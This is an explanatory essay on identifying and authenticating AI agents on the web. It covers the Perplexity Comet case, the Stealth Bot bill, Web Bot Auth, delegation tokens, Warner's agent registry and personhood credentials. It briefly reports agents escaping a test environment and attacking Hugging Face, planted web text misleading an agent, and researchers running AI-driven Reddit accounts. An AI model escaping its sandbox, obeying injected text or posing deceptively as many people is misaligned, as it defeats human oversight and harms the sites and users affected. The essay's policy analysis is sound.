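If Comet identified itself, a logged-in shopper would lose the freedom to choose an assistant without Amazon's consent, but not her anonymity, because Amazon already knows her name. A logged-out shopper would also lose a little privacy, because an uncommon user-agent string would make her visits easier to link. EFF points out in its brief that Amazon's own privacy notice suggests signing out to browse more privately. Some people argue that agents could restore the anonymity shoppers once had in physical shops.

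The civil-liberties groups that supported Perplexity worried mostly about what else Amazon's theory would make a crime. EFF argued that, under that theory, a company could have made unwelcome research a crime just by sending the researcher a letter. ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* lists other software that automates a user's dealings with a site, including ad blockers, translation tools and screen readers for people with low vision.

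The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight Institute, concentrates on journalists and academics, who often cannot study a large platform without automation. It quotes an earlier ruling that likened automated collection to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* called the decision a win for "user control" and independent journalism. These are good reasons not to treat a disguised browser as a break-in, but weaker reasons to oppose a civil duty to identify an agent, which Congress is now considering.

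### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced H.R. 9915, the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, on 23 July 2026. The text Lee posted (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a bot as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website. The definition names AI agents, but also any "client" or "user agent", both ordinary technical terms for a web browser. It has no exception for software that a person operates by hand.

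The bill treats a bot as a "stealth bot" if it visits a site without first identifying itself, including through an accurate user-agent string. A bot also qualifies if it doesn't disclose its "specific nature and purpose" when it requests access, including any planned use of the page's content, such as search indexing or AI training. Read literally, the bill would make Chrome a stealth bot because Chrome doesn't disclose why its user is visiting a site. Brave would fail both requirements because its user-agent string is also inaccurate. Courts would surely resist this literal reading, but the drafters could have ruled it out with one sentence.

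The bill's first prohibition applies to anyone who deploys a stealth bot, directs one or causes someone else to deploy one, but only if they do so in a manner reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation. The second forbids intentionally concealing a bot's nature so that it appears to be a human user, "for use in connection with a generative AI model or service". It does not mention stealth bots or harm. Someone whose bot stated its purpose honestly but pretended to be human could break the second rule without breaking the first.

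The bill does not require a bot to disclose its principal. It requires the bot's identity, but a user-agent string normally names only the software, and the bill does not clearly require even the operator's name. However, a bot's purpose can reveal more than a name. A website owner who learns that a visitor is testing the site for racial discrimination can change how the site behaves without knowing who the visitor is.

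The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could seek injunctions and up to $53,000 per violation, but the bill, like California's AB 410, does not define what counts as one violation. State attorneys general could also sue, for damages among other things, but website owners would get no new right to sue. The bill gives the FTC no power to issue regulations, so the agency could not exempt research or prescribe a format for the statement of purpose. Yet the section on state lawsuits refers to violations of regulations, which the bill does not authorize anyone to issue.

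### Four automated visitors

In 2016, ProPublica's reporters studied Amazon's prices with a program that simulated a shopper without a Prime subscription. According to EFF, they found that Amazon's algorithm was hiding the best deals from many customers. If the program had stated its purpose, Amazon could have shown it different results. The program would be a stealth bot under H.R. 9915, but the first prohibition probably would not apply. A modest number of page requests would hardly burden Amazon's servers, and any harm to its "commercial operation" would come from the published findings, not from the manner of access. The second prohibition would not apply either, because the program did not use generative AI.

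If the reporters repeated the study with an AI agent posing as a series of shoppers, the second prohibition would apply even if the agent caused no harm. The same deception with an old script would be lawful, although the prohibition might still cover it if the researchers later used a language model to analyse the results, because "in connection with" is such a loose phrase.

The reporter investigating a letting agency, from the discussion of EU law, is in a worse position. Suppose her AI agent fills in 200 enquiry forms on the agency's website under invented names, half of them for applicants on housing benefit. The AI agent has to seem human for the test to work. The bill has no exception for journalism, and if each form counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $10.6 million. The FTC might well leave her alone, but any state attorney general with affected residents could sue,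 including one on good terms with the landlord. She could raise a First Amendment defence, but only after being sued. As in Europe, she would be safer typing the enquiries herself.

An established web archive could comply more easily. The Internet Archive's crawler already has a name and a public page describing it. If it also stated its purpose, it would not be a stealth bot, and the first prohibition would not apply no matter how much load it put on a site. The archive might struggle to disclose "any proposed use" of pages that historians will consult in fifty years. A bigger problem is that a company about to delete an embarrassing page could recognise the crawler and block it. The FTC might be unable to sue a charity, because the FTC's governing statute largely exempts nonprofits, but that exemption would not stop states from suing.

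Amazon lost its case against Perplexity over a personal shopping agent. The question of who "accesses" the site would not arise under the bill, because its first prohibition covers anyone who directs a bot or causes its deployment, which could include the shopper as well as Perplexity. A single order doesn't burden a seller's servers, but the seller might argue that an agent that skips advertisements burdens its commercial operation.

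The second prohibition fits Amazon's complaint better. It would apply to whoever disguised the agent, which would be Perplexity, not the shopper. Perplexity could reply that using Chrome's user-agent string only identifies a piece of software and isn't a claim that a human is clicking.

An agent that complied with the bill would not have to name the shopper. It might still have to reveal that it was comparing prices before it had seen any, and a seller that adjusts its prices could use that information. The bill would not require the seller to give the agent access.

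### Publishers and their critics

News publishers have pressed hardest for the bill. "We are drowning in bot traffic", said Danielle Coffey of their trade group, the News/Media Alliance, who argued that the traffic makes it harder to serve readers. Publishers can ask specific crawlers to stay away, or block them, but both methods depend on a crawler giving its real name. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) summarises reporting by *Digiday* that some crawlers identify themselves as ordinary browsers and route their requests through home internet connections. A publisher that receives millions of such requests can't easily tell whether they come from a search engine, an AI company or a firm that resells the articles.

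The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* presents the bill as a way for publishers to block stealth bots and control their content. Rep. Laurel Lee lists The New York Times, Condé Nast and Reddit among the bill's supporters.

The publishers' case is strong against companies that copy the web in bulk. A company loses no personal anonymity when its crawler identifies itself, and the publisher bears the cost of serving the pages. Enforcement will be difficult, because the FTC would first have to trace crawlers whose operators already work hard to hide them. But a penalty of up to $53,000 per violation would worry any firm with assets in the United States, given how many requests a crawler makes.

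According to Brown, Re:Create, a coalition that campaigns for balanced copyright law, objects that some journalists need automated tools that do not reveal an investigation to its subject, for example when they study changing prices or discrimination by algorithms. Writing about the campaign against bots, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that automated visitors have long done useful work on the open web, including security testing, comparison shopping, checks on accessibility for disabled people, and archiving, though he thinks AI has raised the stakes.

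The publishers still have a case, but these objections show that the bill covers far too much. A reporter who sends 200 enquiries hardly needs the same rule as a crawler that makes two million requests. Congress could require only bulk collectors to disclose their purpose, and could exempt research and journalism from the ban on posing as human.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and Brown found no further action by 23 September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill by early August, and it was awaiting the governor's signature, according to TollBit (2026), a company that helps websites charge bots for access. That bill, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, protects only news publishers' sites.

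## Signed agent traffic and registries of agents

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require bots to send an accurate user-agent string, but any program can fake one. Engineers from Cloudflare, Google and Amazon are working on a way for an agent's operator to sign each request cryptographically, so that websites can verify who operates the agent. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a federal registry of agents, and the largest platforms would have to admit the agents listed in it. Both schemes are designed to identify operators, so they could also identify a person who runs her own agent.

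### From a published key to a signed request

A digital signature uses a pair of matching numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If even one character of the message has changed, the check fails.

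Web Bot Auth applies this method to web traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group for it on 23 October 2025, according to the IETF's *WG Action* notice. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a protocol that uses RFC 9421, a general standard from 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web request.

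Suppose the booking company that works for Anna Weber, the patient in the fertility-clinic example, sends its agent to clinics' websites instead of phoning them. The company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own site. When the agent requests a page from a clinic, it includes the public key's address and a signature, which must cover the clinic's domain or the page's full address, the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.

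The clinic's server fetches the public key from the company's site, unless it already has a recent copy, and checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are valid, the clinic can apply a rule to that company, such as a limit of 100 pages an hour. The clinic and the company need no earlier dealings, whereas passwords would require the company to arrange one with every site.

The protocol's minimum requirements leave some gaps. Meunier and Major recommend that a signature expire within 24 hours. If it covers only the clinic's domain, anyone who copies it before then can attach it to a request for any other page on the site. An agent can prevent most of this by also signing the page address and adding a random number that it uses only once, but the draft does not require either. A signature also does not cover the contents of a form unless the agent adds a digest of them, so by default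 it does not prove what the agent wrote in a booking request. If someone steals the private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its site and wait for other sites to refresh their copies.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the private key matching a public key at the stated address. If the address belongs to a company the clinic knows, the clinic can reasonably hold that company responsible. If the address is unfamiliar, the clinic can recognise the same visitor next time but does not know who runs the agent or whether it is harmless. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

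The signature does not reveal that the agent is acting for Anna. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes authenticating the user behind an agent, and Meunier and Major forbid tying a signing key to a specific human. Web Bot Auth therefore discloses at most who operates the agent.

Most web requests carry no signature, Meunier and Major write, and a site's owner cannot infer from a missing one whether the visitor is a person, a bot or someone hiding. The charter also excludes methods for distinguishing people from non-participating bots. A site that turned away all unsigned visitors as bots would lose nearly everyone, and accepting them all as human would let in every undeclared bot.

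Signing is simplest when the operator runs the agent on its own servers. It is harder for an agent like Perplexity's Comet, which sends requests from the user's computer. If Perplexity put its private key on every user's computer, users could copy it. Perplexity could instead have each browser ask its servers to sign every request, but the servers would then receive a record of every site the agent visited. It could also give each browser its own key, but that key would identify a single user on every site the agent visited.

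The signature also leaves out the agent's purpose, which the Stealth Bot bill would require a bot to disclose. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public "card" on which an operator would list its identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. A search engine would lose little by publishing a card, but a newspaper investigating a letting agency would reveal its investigation by doing so.

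### How a user passes on permission

A delegation token is signed evidence of what a user has allowed an agent to do, much like the wallet attestations that the European Commission has suggested. These tokens are usually based on OAuth, the standard that lets people connect one app to an account on another without sharing their password. Anna signs in to the service that holds her account and approves a request, such as letting the booking company's agent view and move her appointments at one clinic until 31 December. The service then issues the agent a token, a block of signed data with fields for the issuer, the user, the agent, the intended recipient, the permitted actions and the expiry date.

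The clinic's server checks the issuer's signature and each of the limits. If the agent tries to order a copy of Anna's medical records, the server refuses because the token does not list that action. If a dishonest employee at the clinic sends the token to a pharmacy, the pharmacy's server rejects it because the token names a different recipient.

Tobin South and colleagues adapted this method to AI agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They proposed one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and limits what the agent may do. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for signing in, argued in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that agents should act openly on a user's behalf instead of passing as the user. Comet passes as the user by presenting the shopper's own cookie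 to Amazon. With a delegation token, Amazon could tell Comet from the shopper, and the shopper could withdraw Comet's permission without changing her password.

A token that names Anna amounts to principal disclosure, but a token, like a wallet attestation, does not have to name her. The consultant Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that an agent can show it has the authority to do something without necessarily revealing who gave it that authority. She makes this point in an account of the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, where several groups discussed agents.

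Participants in San Francisco also discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. This matters when an agent creates a second agent to do part of a job, because the clinic may need to know whether Anna's permission extends to the second one. A record of the whole chain of delegation would show this and help settle who is liable for a mistake.

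Such records can also reveal too much. Flanagan imagines a traveller who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No single company in the transaction needs to know all of this, but a detailed token passed from one agent to the next could put it in several companies' logs. Leaving out her name would help only a little if her employer could recognise her from the other details.

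Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other standards. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent uses a browser that another company runs, and both sign the request. The browser's signature proves that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act. The example also shows how easily a key can be linked to a name, since Alice's agent publishes its key at "agent.alice.example". This seems at odds with the draft's rule against tying keys to individuals.

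Card networks have a stronger reason to identify the customer. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, also uses HTTP Message Signatures. The signature indicates whether an agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can attach data that helps a shop recognise an existing customer. At the checkout this data reveals little, because the shop needs payment details and usually a delivery address anyway. If the agent sends the same data while comparing prices, the shop could link the comparison to the customer's past purchases. A shopper who wants to browse anonymously needs an agent that withholds the data until she decides to buy.

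### From IDs to a federal registry

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an early case for identifying AI systems, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of a system, such as one chat session, an identifier that people dealing with it could use to look up relevant information. A user could check whether the system had a safety certification, and an investigator could find out whom to question after an incident. Such an identifier is much more precise than a company's signing key, which may cover a million customers. This precision helps the investigator, but if an instance used the same identifier on several sites, the sites' owners could link its visits.

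Warner's AI AGENT Act would set up a registry for a different reason: to stop large platforms from shutting out independent agents. He released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill alone on 21 July as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Like the Stealth Bot bill, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

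The June text, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would cover online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Users could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, change account settings, and manage their posts and other interactions. Platforms would have to give these agents an interface on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but could charge for heavy use in proportion to the cost and risk of providing access.

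An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent used the interface. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it complies, and the FTC or an approved certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The agent could not favour its own interests over the user's or use her data for advertising. It would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to her on request. The FTC could remove a provider that broke these duties, and no contract could waive the duties.

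The draft would also have the FTC count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. California's AB 410 and the Stealth Bot bill did not specify how to count violations.

Much of this depends on technology that is not ready. The draft directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or write standards for revocable delegation credentials and for verifying an agent's identity and registration. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that anyone can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. A regulator would need such records to tell an honest mistake from disloyalty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the bill as introduced does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority, for example because text planted on a web page misled it.

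Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill does not address agents that, like Comet, control a user's own browser. Warner would instead give agents a separate access route, which Perplexity might see no reason to use after winning its appeal. But the June draft would let a platform deny access to any custodial user agent whose provider had not registered, and Amazon could argue that this covers Comet, whichever route it uses.

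When he introduced the bill, Warner cited an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI reported on 21 July that its own agents had carried out the attack after escaping a test environment. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents took part. The incident strongly supports testing models securely, which another of Warner's bills would require. But it does little to support a registry of shopping agents, because escaped agents will not register.

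### Small operators and people who run their own agents

The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls the FTC's list a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents" in a one-page summary of the draft. Any such list can shut out small but honest operators.

Signing is easy with Web Bot Auth. A student with a domain name can publish a key in an afternoon. But a valid signature from an unknown student does not oblige anyone to let her agent in. Meunier and Major also allow a proxy, a company whose servers stand in front of a website, to check signatures for it, so she may never deal with the site's owner. Cloudflare, where Meunier works, does this kind of filtering for many sites. If a few such companies each kept a list of accepted agents, an agent missing from the lists would lose access to much of the web at once.

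The IETF foresaw some of this danger. Under its charter, the working group is supposed to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the openness of the web. The group planned to finish its protocol specifications by April 2026, but in July Meunier and Major's proposal was still an individual draft that the group had not adopted.

Warner's bill would give small operators more protection against platforms. Under the June text, a platform that refused an agent on security or privacy grounds would have to explain its reasons to the provider and the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could then appeal to the FTC. Web Bot Auth doesn't require websites to offer explanations, time for fixes or appeals.

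But the bill would also make the FTC a gatekeeper. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), upheld the President's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, and she thinks the FTC may now be less independent than the registration requirement needs it to be. The grounds for removing a provider include failing to act as an "ordinarily prudent person" would, a standard broad enough for a hostile official to use against a company the White House dislikes.

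The June draft treats people who run their own agents as providers. If Anna built an agent and ran it on her laptop, she would have to register with the FTC before it could use a large platform's interface. She would then owe herself duties of care and loyalty that she could not waive, and would have to keep records for herself. This makes little sense as consumer protection. But counting as a provider may also help her, because the right to appoint an agent covers only agents from registered providers, and she might otherwise have no right to use her own. Congress could give her that right without requiring her to register. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the July bill as assuming that people will get their agents from companies, which suggests that the drafters gave little thought to people like Anna.

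The draft doesn't specify what a registration must contain or whether the public could read it. A company's entry would reveal nothing about its customers, but Anna's would presumably contain her name and reveal that she runs an agent. Such a registry would resemble the file at the mayor's office in Stratton, particularly since the right to appoint an agent covers managing social media posts. A woman who writes about politics under a pseudonym would have to register with a federal agency before her own agent could post for her through the interface.

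Goodman thinks the bill's focus on commerce avoids the most serious First Amendment arguments, but overlooks how much speech the June text covers. The government could reply, and a court might accept, that the woman remains free to post by hand or to use a company's agent, alternatives that Stratton did not offer its canvassers. Exempting people who run an agent only for themselves would be simpler.

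### Linking one person's visits

If Anna runs her own agent and signs every request with one key, others can use that key to link her visits, even if the signature doesn't include her name. The repeated serial number linked the patient's phone calls in the same way in the earlier example. Giving each person their own signing key is therefore worse for privacy than an ordinary browser, whose user-agent string millions of people may share.

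The simplest defence is for the operator to sign with one key for all its customers. If the booking company does this, the clinic learns only that the visitor is one of those customers, which hides Anna well if the company is large. This defence helps only people who use a company's agent, and the company can still record everything Anna does through the agent.

An agent can also use a different identifier for each site. In Web Bot Auth the identifier is the address where the key is published, so a hosting service could publish thousands of addresses and give Anna a separate one for each clinic. Each clinic could recognise her agent when it returned, but the clinics could not use the key to match their records. With delegation tokens, a sign-in service can similarly give each recipient a different number for the same user. The service that issues the identifiers could still link them all.

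Another method, selective disclosure, limits what a token reveals. The issuer scrambles each fact separately and signs the whole set, and Anna's agent unscrambles only the facts that a clinic needs. It could prove that it has permission to book an appointment without revealing her date of birth. But the issuer's signature is unique, so if the agent shows the same token to two clinics, they can compare signatures and discover that they have the same customer. To prevent this, the agent needs a fresh token for each clinic or a proof that hides the signature too. The same would apply to wallet attestations if they used this method.

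### A bot that proves it is allowed without saying which bot it is

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) object to identifying individual operators at all. They warn that a housing site could block bots that monitor it for discrimination, a shop could block price-comparison bots, and a government site could block bots that track law enforcement. Bot traffic is also a serious problem for websites. They cite Wikimedia, which attributes about 35 percent of its traffic to bots, and Cloudflare, which puts automated traffic at more than half. Their proposal would let a site limit bot traffic without learning who sent it.

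The operator first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the operator meets its published policy. The anchor might ask for proof of a registered company or a domain name, or for a payment of $100. It then issues a signed endorsement. When the bot first visits a site, it gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor without revealing which endorsement. The site, or a partner that handles these checks, then issues the bot a credential that allows a set number of requests.

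To stop a bot from collecting several credentials, the proof includes a code derived from the endorsement, the site's domain and the current time period. The same bot always produces the same code for the same site and period, which reveals a second request. The bot's codes are different at different sites, and the sites cannot match them.

A limit on each bot works much better than a limit on the whole group. Suppose an anchor has endorsed 1,000 operators and a site is willing to serve each one 100 pages an hour. A group limit would have to be 100,000 pages an hour. If only three operators visited, one of them could use almost all of that and overload the server. With separate credentials, that operator would have to stop at 100 pages, even though the site's owner could not tell which of the 1,000 it was.

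This would partly protect the reporter investigating a letting agency. The agency could not tell that her enquiries came from a newspaper, or block only the newspaper's bot. But if the anchor endorsed only bots, the agency could still tell that the enquiries came from a bot and might answer them differently. Her internet address might also identify her, since the proposal hides only what the credential would reveal.

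In return, the site's owner loses the ability to block a single misbehaving bot, review what a particular bot has done or complain to its operator, because each requires identifying the bot. The anchor can refuse to endorse an operator again, but the site's owner cannot tell it which operator to refuse. Anchors could also become gatekeepers. A $100 fee that is trivial for a company may be too much for a student, and a policy of admitting only registered companies would exclude Anna, even if the cryptography kept the operators it admitted anonymous.

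Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has not yet had significant security analysis. The working group has nonetheless taken it seriously. The IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes each for signatures that identify the operator and credentials that hide the operator's identity at the group's 22 July meeting.

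## Personhood credentials: proving one is human without giving a name

Rescorla and Barnes would let a bot prove that it is allowed to visit a website without revealing which bot it is. A personhood credential does much the same for people. It proves that its holder is a real person, and a different person from every other holder, without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for the idea. Its 32 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and MIT. If such credentials work, a website can check that its visitors are human without asking for their names.

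### One credential each

An issuer of personhood credentials, which might be a government, a charity or a company, must give each person no more than one. It can spot repeat applicants by their identity documents or by a physical feature such as the iris. It can also ask people it already trusts to vouch for newcomers, though someone with two separate circles of friends might then collect two credentials.

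The credential must also give its holder a separate pseudonym at each website, and nobody should be able to connect those pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. A passport number would meet the limit of one per person, but every site that saw it could track the holder. Anonymous tokens would protect privacy, but they would need the same limit to stop a bot farm from collecting a million of them.

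A credential does not reveal who wrote a post or whether an AI wrote it. Its holder can let an AI run her dating profile and use it to defraud somebody. But if a site verifies only one account per credential, she cannot easily run 34 accounts, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit. Adler and colleagues claim only that credentials limit the scale of deception, which helps a forum facing many fake accounts more than it helps the victim of a single dating profile.

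### Proving humanity instead of detecting machines

Detection gets harder as AI improves. Adler and colleagues base their proposal on two things they thought even very capable AI could not do: turn up somewhere in person and forge well-designed cryptography. The cryptography rests on the assumption that nobody, human or AI, will find a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems.

"Personhood Credentials", a 2024 paper, finds faults in every existing way of checking that a user is human. AI can solve the puzzles that websites set to keep bots out. Fees fall hardest on poor users and do little to deter profitable fraud. A selfie with a driving licence reveals far more than the site needs, and AI can fake it. Phone numbers are too easy to get in bulk.

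Tools that detect AI-written text can't catch a network of automated accounts that promotes a political cause only by liking and reposting what real people wrote. Detection tools can also harm people who rely on AI. Adler and colleagues imagine a man who can no longer speak fluently and phones companies using an AI copy of his own voice. A company would be wrong to hang up on him because a detector correctly identified the voice as artificial, so he needs a way to show that a person is using it.

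### The secret, the list and the pseudonym

The cryptography needs a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same input always produces the same string, but nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the input.

Suppose Anna Weber, the fertility patient from the earlier examples, wants a credential. Her phone generates a secret s, a random number too large to guess. The issuer checks that she has not enrolled before and then records a commitment to s. A commitment is like a sealed envelope, in that the issuer cannot see the secret inside and Anna cannot later swap it for another. The issuer publishes a list of everyone's commitments without names.

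When Anna joins a website v, her phone hashes her secret together with the site's address. The result, H(s, v), is her pseudonym there. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the secret in one of the envelopes on the list and that hashing it with the site's address gives this pseudonym. The site can check the proof without learning the secret or which envelope holds it. Adler and colleagues sketch a version that works in much the same way but lists public keys instead of envelopes.

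Say Anna is one of 500,000 people enrolled by the issuer, and she joins a fertility forum and a site for debating rent control. Her pseudonym might be 7c1e at the forum and b940 at the rent site (real ones would be much longer). If she tries to open another account at the forum, her phone can only produce 7c1e again, because the proof would fail for any other string. The forum refuses because 7c1e already has an account. The rent site can do the same with b940. If either site bans her, she cannot return under a new pseudonym.

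If the two sites compared their records to find shared users, one would have 7c1e and the other b940, and without her secret they could not tell that the strings belong to the same person. Each site knows only that its user is one of 500,000 people. A site that wanted to allow each person three unconnected accounts could have the phone add a number from one to three before hashing.

### Collusion and theft

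The issuer may know that Anna enrolled and which envelope is hers. If the issuer and the forum pool their records, they have her name, her envelope and the string 7c1e, but they still need her secret, s, to connect them. Her own phone must generate s, because an issuer that chose it could compute her pseudonym at every website.

Colluders could try to identify Anna from other evidence. If she enrolled at 10:02 and somebody joined the forum at 10:03, the timing might reveal that it was her. Her internet address, or an email address she gave to both sites, might also identify her. Adler and colleagues accept that a credential does not stop the ordinary tracking of people online.

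The system's privacy also makes it easier for an issuer to cheat. The issuer could add envelopes for people who do not exist, and accounts opened with them would pass every check, because a site cannot see which envelope a user holds. Probably only an audit of the issuer would uncover the fraud.

Theft is more serious for the holder. Someone who copies Anna's secret can compute all her pseudonyms and, if he can see the sites' records, find every account she has ever opened with the credential. He can also join sites she has never visited and use up her place there.

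To stop the thief, the issuer has to cancel Anna's envelope. If it deleted the record of which envelope was hers, as it should to protect her privacy, it can't tell which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire quickly so that a stolen one soon stops working. But a replacement with a new secret would give Anna a new pseudonym on every site. She would have to persuade each site that she was still the same member, and a banned troll could report a theft and return as a newcomer. If the issuer makes replacement difficult to prevent this, it will also penalize honest people who lose their phones.

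### World ID

The largest working system of this kind is World ID. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, developed it under the name Worldcoin and launched it in July 2023. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether World ID met their requirements and stated that they were not endorsing it, though they thanked a Tools for Humanity employee for his help.

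To enrol, a person looks into the Orb, which photographs their irises in high resolution, partly in infrared light. Software converts the images into an iris code and compares it with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. Two scans of the same eye never match exactly, so the system has to measure how similar the codes are. It cannot store only a hash of each code, because a tiny difference between scans would produce a completely different hash.

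World has changed what it stores several times. According to the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025), which supervises the project in the EU, the Worldcoin Foundation kept iris codes as plain text in a database until 14 May 2024. It then began splitting each code into shares. In a simplified version, three databases might store the digit 7 as 3, 9 and 5, which add up to 17, and only the last digit of the total counts. Someone with only two of the shares learns nothing about the digit. Together, the databases can measure how similar two codes are without any of them having access to either code.

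The protection fails if the holders combine their shares. In 2024 the holders included the Foundation's own German subsidiary, and the Foundation pointed to contracts that penalised anyone who recombined the shares. Outside holders with no common owner would be a more convincing safeguard.

Tools for Humanity told the Spanish data protection authority in January 2026 that its newest system anonymises data as soon as it leaves the Orb (letter reproduced in AEPD, 2026). Users keep their encrypted biometric data on their phones.

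World set out to verify a billion people. By April 2026 its Orbs had verified nearly 18 million, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider. That seems to be the latest public count, and it is about three times the number of sign-ups in July 2024 but only about one person in 450 worldwide. Tools for Humanity began laying off staff in June.

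Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) likewise describes a struggle to win over ordinary users. World has responded by making the credential useful in more places. In April it announced links with Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign. In October it offered banks a package against deepfakes and identity fraud, as Webrazzi's *Sam Altman'ın World'ünden bankalara özel kimlik doğrulama çözümü* (2026) reports. The same month it opened its World ID app to people in more than 150 countries. The app handles three kinds of proof, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that one of them, Proof of Human, still requires a visit to an Orb.

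### What the regulators objected to

In December 2024 the Bavarian authority reprimanded the Foundation for the plain-text database. It also ordered the Foundation to erase the codes and shares it had collected through its European subsidiary, to obtain explicit consent in future and to let people have their data erased. The company told the authority that it would appeal (Bavarian Data Protection Authority, 2024). Each of the main orders carries a €50,000 penalty if the Foundation ignores it, and the authority kept the right to impose separate fines.

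The Foundation had argued that iris codes were not personal data, because it did not link them to names and used them to recognise "a person", not a particular one. This fairly describes what a website sees, but it is less convincing about the issuer. To refuse someone a second credential, the issuer's system has to recognise her when she returns, and it does so by measuring a feature of her body that she cannot change.

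The Foundation also claimed that nobody else could turn a photograph of an eye into a matching code, because outsiders had neither the camera nor the software. Tools for Humanity has since published the Orb's hardware design and much of its code so that outsiders can audit them, which is good for trust but weakens the Foundation's argument.

The right to erasure is the part of data protection law that conflicts most directly with the limit of one credential per person. If Anna can have her iris code deleted, the system will not recognise her when she returns, and she can enrol again with a new secret. World could cancel her old credential at the same time so that she never held two at once, but she would still escape any bans attached to it. The Foundation warned that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID. That seems exaggerated, because Anna would have to visit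 an Orb each time she enrolled again. She could do this a few times, but not often enough to run a bot farm.

Damien Kieran, then World's chief privacy officer, said the decision concerned processes that World had abandoned, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*. He was only partly right, because the orders also cover the split codes.

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, had already imposed a temporary ban on Worldcoin, which the High Court left in place in March 2024, as JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024) reports. When Tools for Humanity prepared to return with a new site in Barcelona, the AEPD issued a formal warning on 13 February 2026. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* stresses that the warning is neither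 a fine nor a finding that the company broke the law. The AEPD reasoned that a code that can show whether someone has enrolled before may still be biometric data, no matter how the company splits it. It also doubted that users fully control data they can reach only through the company's app, and it wanted the company to consider alternatives without biometrics.

A Kenyan court ordered Worldcoin to delete thousands of people's biometric data because the company had not assessed the privacy risks before collecting it (Kirui, 2025, *Worldcoin Ordered to Delete Biometric Data in Kenya Over Privacy Breach*). The Philippine privacy commission ordered World to stop scanning irises. BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH* reports that the commission found no technical proof for the claim that the Orb deletes biometric data within seconds. World planned to appeal the order.

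The Philippine commission also suggested that registering in person was enough to show that someone is not a bot. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the person has already registered elsewhere. A regulator that wants a less intrusive method needs one that also catches repeat applicants, such as checking identity documents.

### Credentials from governments

Governments already keep records meant to give each citizen one identity, so they could issue personhood credentials without scanning anyone's eyes. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer one to every holder of a tax number. The state would record that a number had been used, but not which credential its holder received. A private issuer could also build on state documents. Many passports contain a chip with signed data, and software can prove that a passport is genuine without revealing whose it is. British Columbia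 already issues a similar "Person Credential".

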